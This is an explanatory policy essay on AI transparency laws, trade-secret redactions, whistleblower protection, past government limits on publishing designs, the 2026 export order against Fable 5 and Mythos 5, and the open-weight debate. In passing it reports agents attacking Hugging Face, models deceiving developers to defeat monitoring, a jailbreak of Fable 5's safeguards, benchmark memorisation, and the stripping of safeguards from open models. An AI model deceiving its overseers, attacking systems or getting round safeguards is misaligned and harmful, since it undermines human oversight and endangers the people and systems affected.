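IBM's score suggests that secrecy about things like training data and labour is largely a choice, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model. Companies earn points on the index for disclosing information, whether or not it is accurate. To verify a published figure for computing power or a description of training data, an auditor would have to compare it with the company's own records, which most companies can refuse to open unless a law requires it.

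## What must developers disclose by law, and what may they keep secret?

Several laws require AI developers to disclose some of their records, but none requires them to publish a complete design. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act already lets officials demand technical documents.

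### Who has to tell what to whom

The three state laws share most of their definitions. They cover developers of *frontier models*, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put most duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

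| Law | Who is covered | What the public gets | What only officials or auditors get | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, in published documents |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | As in California |
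| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | The same, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York; auditors also see unredacted documents | The same, including from officials' copy of the audit |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Technical documents on request; serious incident reports for the most advanced models | Trade secrets, from business customers but not from the EU's AI Office |

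Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a capability is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. Its report on a new model must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. These provisions do not require a developer to reveal its training recipe.

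The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer to train. If Anthropic's figures include every later round of training, as the legal definition does, the company does not have to report on those models under the state laws. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

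New York's lawmakers replaced much of the original RAISE Act with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting and publication rules, so the state could require more without passing another law.

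Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor, the first such requirement in the US according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). According to the law firm Akerman, California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for checking that a developer follows its own framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these at the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

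The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. Even so, the industry group TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, had earlier objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then added rules on who could carry out the audits.

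The EU law covers far more models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough threshold of 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model that generates language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

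Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to demonstrate compliance. Signatories keep their technical documentation for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. When a business that builds on the model requests the documentation, they normally provide it within 14 days. The code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it. Under a separate chapter for models with systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories report to the AI Office on each model's risks and safeguards, and publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

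### The trade-secret clauses

California lets a frontier developer make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois use nearly identical wording.

Most training recipes qualify as trade secrets, and the redaction clauses contain no exception for a secret that is itself the source of a danger. The developer also makes the first decision about which redactions are "necessary". The attorney general can sue over a document that doesn't comply, but would probably have to demand the unredacted original first to find out what was missing.

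In a 2024 competition case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court said any disclosure of trade secrets must be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate", and balanced the investigators' needs against commercial confidentiality (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A neutral body could apply a similar test to an AI developer's redactions.

The EU AI Act treats trade secrets differently depending on who receives the information. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must inform business customers "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect intellectual property rights" and trade secrets. The duty to give documents to the AI Office has no such qualification, but whatever officials obtain, "including trade secrets, shall be treated in accordance with the confidentiality obligations" in Article 78.

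Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, protects the confidentiality of source code and trade secrets except in cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) describe the overall design as giving sensitive information to narrow audiences in confidence, and information essential for public accountability to everyone.

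### A dangerous ability from a secret method

Suppose a company invents a secret way of training models in simulated computer networks. The method works better than expected, and testers find that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of a power grid.

This discovery alone would not require an incident report in any of the three states. A "critical safety incident" means one of the following:

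- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to the weights, or from loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened;
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might not have qualified, because it caused no known injuries and the agents' behaviour may not have met the definition of deception.

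The company must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using the model internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain the summary through a records request. The redaction clause covers only documents that the developer publishes, so it doesn't apply to the summary, but the summary can leave out the training method anyway.

The company has to tell the public more if it releases the model, because it must then publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It could withhold the recipe as a trade secret and the details of the attack for public safety, but it could not claim that its testers had found nothing dangerous. If it shelves the model instead, no state law requires it to warn the public, or competitors who may be about to try the same kind of training, even though it could give a warning without revealing the recipe.

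From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might come across the finding while checking whether the company followed its own procedures. The auditor could read the test results, but would see the training method only if the audit reasonably required it.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal right to learn the method. Once the model is on the European market, the office can ask for documentation of how the company trained it. The company must also give businesses building on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". That information should include the dangerous ability but need not include its cause.

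It is less clear how the law applies to an unreleased model. The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service the company sells. But the Act exempts models that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", in the text reproduced by ETO AGORA. A prototype of a commercial product doesn't fit that description well, but a company could argue that it does.

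### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Providers of some open-source models do not have to prepare technical documents for the AI Office or for businesses that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also do not need a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, license it so that people can use, modify and share it, and not monetise it. Exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

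This standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition because the provider doesn't have to publish the training code, but it is stricter about licences than the everyday use of "open source". Llama would probably not qualify because Meta restricts how people may use it, while a small Qwen model under the Apache 2.0 licence could.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with 30 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. One with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so its provider would have all the duties even if it published everything. This limit is sensible because publishing weights does not replace a safety test or an incident report.

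The rules are weaker for people who alter a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 surely takes far less, so someone who removes them has none of a provider's duties.

### When employees disclose

Outsiders often need employees to tell them that a company's account is incomplete. But a company can't protect trade secrets or customers' private data if every employee may decide what to share. Whistleblower laws therefore protect disclosures only on certain subjects and to certain people.

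California's SB 53 protects employees who report concerns about AI safety if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

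If an employee shows that protected activity contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Illinois copied the list of protected recipients and added its emergency management agency, but it did not copy these rules of proof. Its act also creates no private right to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to use the state's general whistleblower law. The act exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption cites Section 30, while the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. This looks like a drafting error that could leave the reports' confidentiality in doubt. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

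None of these provisions mentions journalists or outside evaluators. That gap mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, a week before OpenAI's public statement.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe the violations further.

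The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage other employees from openly disagreeing about safety.

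Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share more than the company authorised. A company that invites an evaluator could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may discuss.

SB 53 would probably not protect a conversation with METR, because METR is not among the listed recipients. The researchers might have a stronger claim if they had also raised a specific danger with a manager, but it is unclear from their public account whether they did. Illinois's official auditors aren't on that state's list either, so an employee who volunteers a document that management withheld from the auditor may have no explicit protection under the Illinois act. Adding auditors and evaluators who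 are bound by confidentiality to the lists would close this gap without letting employees publish trade secrets.

### Whether the public can trust the auditor

Auditors with confidential access can answer many of the questions that lead people to ask for openness, without revealing the training recipe to competitors or the weights to attackers. They can compare a company's private risk estimates with its public ones, as METR did at Anthropic, or check that the company ran the tests it described. Publishing the whole design would add little to the answers.

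The public then has to trust the auditor. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the act stops it from hiring another the next year. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Akerman compares SB 315 loosely to US securities law, which relies on disclosure and leaves the public to judge. But after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, despite years of approved accounts, Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Illinois has no such inspector for AI auditors.

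Confidential audits are also less useful when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers discovered that Qwen had memorised test questions by experimenting freely on its downloaded weights. An auditor checking whether a company had followed its own framework would have had little reason to run those experiments.

The EU relies less on private auditors because officials can obtain the documents themselves. However, the AI Office has to know which documents to request and employ people who can understand them, and the public still has to trust the office.

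Illinois could make its audits more credible by giving officials the full report in confidence. The attorney general now receives the same redacted copy as the public, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to more. The change would be small, because any unredacted copy officials hold is already exempt from freedom-of-information requests under the act.

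## When have governments stopped designs from being shared?

Governments have stopped people from sharing designs, including some they had worked out themselves. The main American precedents concern nuclear weapons and encryption, and most of those disputes ended before a higher court settled how far the government's power goes. In June 2026 the US government tried export controls on two AI models, which were off the market for 18 days.

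### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US defence agencies inspect patent applications. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would endanger national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret and holds back the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can keep renewing it. An inventor who ignores one can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal an order to the Commerce Secretary, and they can also claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

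In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had designed. His university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months, before any court had considered whether it violated his freedom of speech.

Secrecy orders would affect very little AI research, because they apply only to inventions that someone has tried to patent. A laboratory that keeps its training recipe as a trade secret never files a patent application. An order also does not bind a rival who finds the same method independently.

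### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when the person who worked it out has never seen a secret document.

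Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. This was a *prior restraint*, an order that forbids publication in advance, and American courts very rarely allow one. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought Morland's article was different because it contained technical details, a specific law covered it, and the harm could be irreversible. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a country build one sooner.

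The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

One trial judge accepted that a court can block the publication of a dangerous design, and no higher court has said whether he was right. The injunction bound only the people in the case. It lasted six months because nobody else published the design during that time.

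No American law treats AI research as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a law that did so a classic prior restraint. A government would probably struggle to apply the *Progressive* precedent to an ordinary training method, since it would have to show a danger comparable to that of a hydrogen bomb.

### Encryption and the right to publish code

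Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. Officials applied this rule to Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and he sued in 1995.

In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. They held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas to each other. They found the licensing system unlawful because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for adequate court review. But the appeals court withdrew the ruling that September so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

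Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs online for his course. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the programs without a licence, but would need one to export the same chapter in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that source code is protected speech, but added that the government may regulate code because of what the code does. It sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider under the new rules.

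*Junger* therefore remains good authority that source code is speech, but neither case decided whether the government may require a licence for dangerous code. Both cases also concerned text that programmers write and read, so it is uncertain whether they apply to model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to count as speech because they are models of expression.

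Rozenshtein's view seems closer to how people use weights. Researchers study them, but most people download a model to run it. Even so, a law that required a licence to publish weights would be safer in court if it had clear standards, short deadlines and quick judicial review, the protections that the *Bernstein* judges found missing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, likewise thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

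### Why export rules usually exempt published information

The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published software or technology. It counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example on a website. A laboratory might need a licence to send an unpublished technical document to an engineer abroad, but not to send a paper it has already posted online.

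Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The exemption also makes practical sense, because requiring a licence to export a file that anyone in Beijing can download would burden only the people who obey the rule.

Published weights very probably qualify. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models, and the rule excluded models whose weights were public, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it.

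The exemption is less certain to apply if a developer's licence forbids people to pass the files on, because that restricts further distribution. The exemption is also only a regulation, so the Commerce Department could try to exclude weights from it, as it already does with some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns. The courts would then have to decide whether weights are speech.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

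On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos model, with safeguards against hacking. According to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the US. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

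According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials also told Anthropic about a *jailbreak*, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, that could help users find software flaws.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) sets out the company's objections:

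- **The evidence was thin.** The government had described one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.
- **Other models could do the same.** The demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known, and publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.
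- **The standard was impossible to meet.** Anthropic did not think any developer could prevent every jailbreak. If one narrow failure justified a recall, new models would almost stop coming out.
- **The process was unfair.** Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter that weekend. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the best case for the government, which is that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later.

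That is a reasonable approach to a hosted model, since the developer can switch the model back on if the alarm proves false. But it works only if officials explain the problem so the developer can fix it. The letter gave no specifics, and a worldwide ban was much broader than the stated concern about military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February.

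On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the whole order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. For a time, the filters also sent some ordinary coding and debugging to an older model. Anthropic promised the government access to future models before release. It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the order.

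Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the safeguards first, as *The Wall Street Journal* had reported.

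### Is using a hosted model an export?

A foreign customer who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on those servers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, without possession of the technology.

Export law covers sending a controlled item abroad. It also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US, which is called a *deemed export*. Lutnick's order depended on treating access to the model as either an export or a deemed export.

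The department's past positions count against it. In 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators do not think it already has that power.

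The department could reply that access amounts to release, because customers can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that experts can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its *object code*, the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export. So giving someone a product does not normally count as releasing what they could laboriously extract from it.

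If letting someone question Fable 5 releases the model, as the department's theory holds, then offering it as a service open to hundreds of millions of people arguably publishes it, and published software is generally exempt.

Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This fits the danger better, because an answer containing a working attack does cross the border. But the order covered whole models and did not mention particular answers. The government's case was probably strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them the weights reveals the technology.

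Lutnick cited two legal powers for the order. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the department had never used it before. The other concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, which makes it an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadian civilians, such as accountants. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before any court had ruled on it.

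The threat of another order still puts some pressure on companies. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Under that process, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

### The open-weight dispute of July 2026

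Three weeks after the government lifted the order, Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, and US officials were considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, which the government could not switch off. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), citing Axios, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings as options. The Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that mainly restricts what companies may send to a listed firm. A listing might therefore not stop Americans from downloading weights the firm had already published.

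On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published their letter defending open weights. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observed that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

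Dario Amodei's reply of 27 July agreed with much of the letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models because it would protect companies like his from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them after release.

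The signatories argued that wide access helps defenders, because they need models as capable as the attackers' and because more people would find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence takes years.

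The signatories have a stronger case in computer security, where defenders can often write a patch quickly. Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate an attack on its systems supports them. Amodei's concern is stronger in biology, because nobody can vaccinate the world's population that quickly.

Amodei also wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories did not ask for this, but they welcomed testing by the wider community, warned against "premature restrictions" and wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a hosted model that the developer can correct, but it is risky for openly released weights because nobody can recall them.

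Mandatory tests with a pass mark could ban some open-weight models, even though Amodei opposes a ban on the whole category. A company that hosts a model can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a bad result might mean that the developer can't publish it at all. Testing also wouldn't settle the argument about defenders, because it can measure whether a model helps someone design a virus but not how quickly governments would distribute a vaccine.

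Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position similar to Amodei's. It calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else.

### China's policy on open release

The Chinese government promotes open models but has not given up control of them. President Xi Jinping said on 17 July that countries should encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned next to the need for AI to remain secure and controllable. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise require equal emphasis on development and security.

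Webster sees an unresolved tension here. The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so it presumably did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3, despite its greater hacking ability.

Open release benefits China by spreading Chinese technology, helping start-ups attract staff and investment, and undercutting expensive American services. It also lets other companies host models that their developers lack the chips to serve widely.

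Webster doubts the common prediction that China will restrict open models once dissidents can use them, because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience still has to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that by late July the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models.

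### What has happened since July

On 4 August the White House showed leading developers its framework for testing models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight models. Officials might review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply. Developers submit models voluntarily, though some in the industry thought it risky to refuse. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system.

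Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. Members of Congress focused on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using these models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the Department of Defense to prohibit models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from them.

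Such rules will be hard to apply. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on 20 November. It found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. A contractor may not know that a supplier built its product on a retrained Qwen model. The report describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and compares it to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

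Zhou reports that Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October.

The Commerce Department, meanwhile, returned to controlling hardware. In November it announced a rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

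### Restrictions before and after publication

Whether a restriction works depends heavily on whether the design is already public.

| Restriction | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order or injunction | Can delay others if nobody else has the design | Achieves almost nothing |
| Export licence | Can limit who receives the weights; legally doubtful for hosted access | Generally does not apply |
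| Mandatory safety test | Can change or stop a release | Can warn users and defenders |
| Ban on government purchases | May make release less profitable | Reduces official use, but not misuse |
| Chip controls | Make it harder to train the next model | Make it harder to run the largest models |
| Rules for hosting companies | Can require checks on customers | Can limit rented use, but not private copies |

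Before a model is published, officials know who holds its weights and can deal with one company, but a national law cannot stop a foreign developer. The US could prevent Meta from publishing a model, while only the Chinese government could prevent Z.ai. An article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would work only if it included China, and thinks the danger of biological weapons could give China a reason to cooperate.

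According to a separate article in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the US. Losing open access may be acceptable for a model with a serious and proven danger, but for most models the controls would remove the benefits of openness for little gain in safety.

Once the files are published, governments have to control something else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most promising chokepoint for the largest models, but controls on them come too late for anyone who already has the hardware.

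As reported in the press, the White House framework is poorly suited to the problem. It concentrates on closed models, which a developer can correct or switch off after release, and initially exempts American open-weight models, for which testing before release is the last chance to prevent a mistake. The exemption does little harm while American open models are weaker than closed ones, but if an open model had a breakthrough in hacking ability, officials would have to test it before its developer published the weights.
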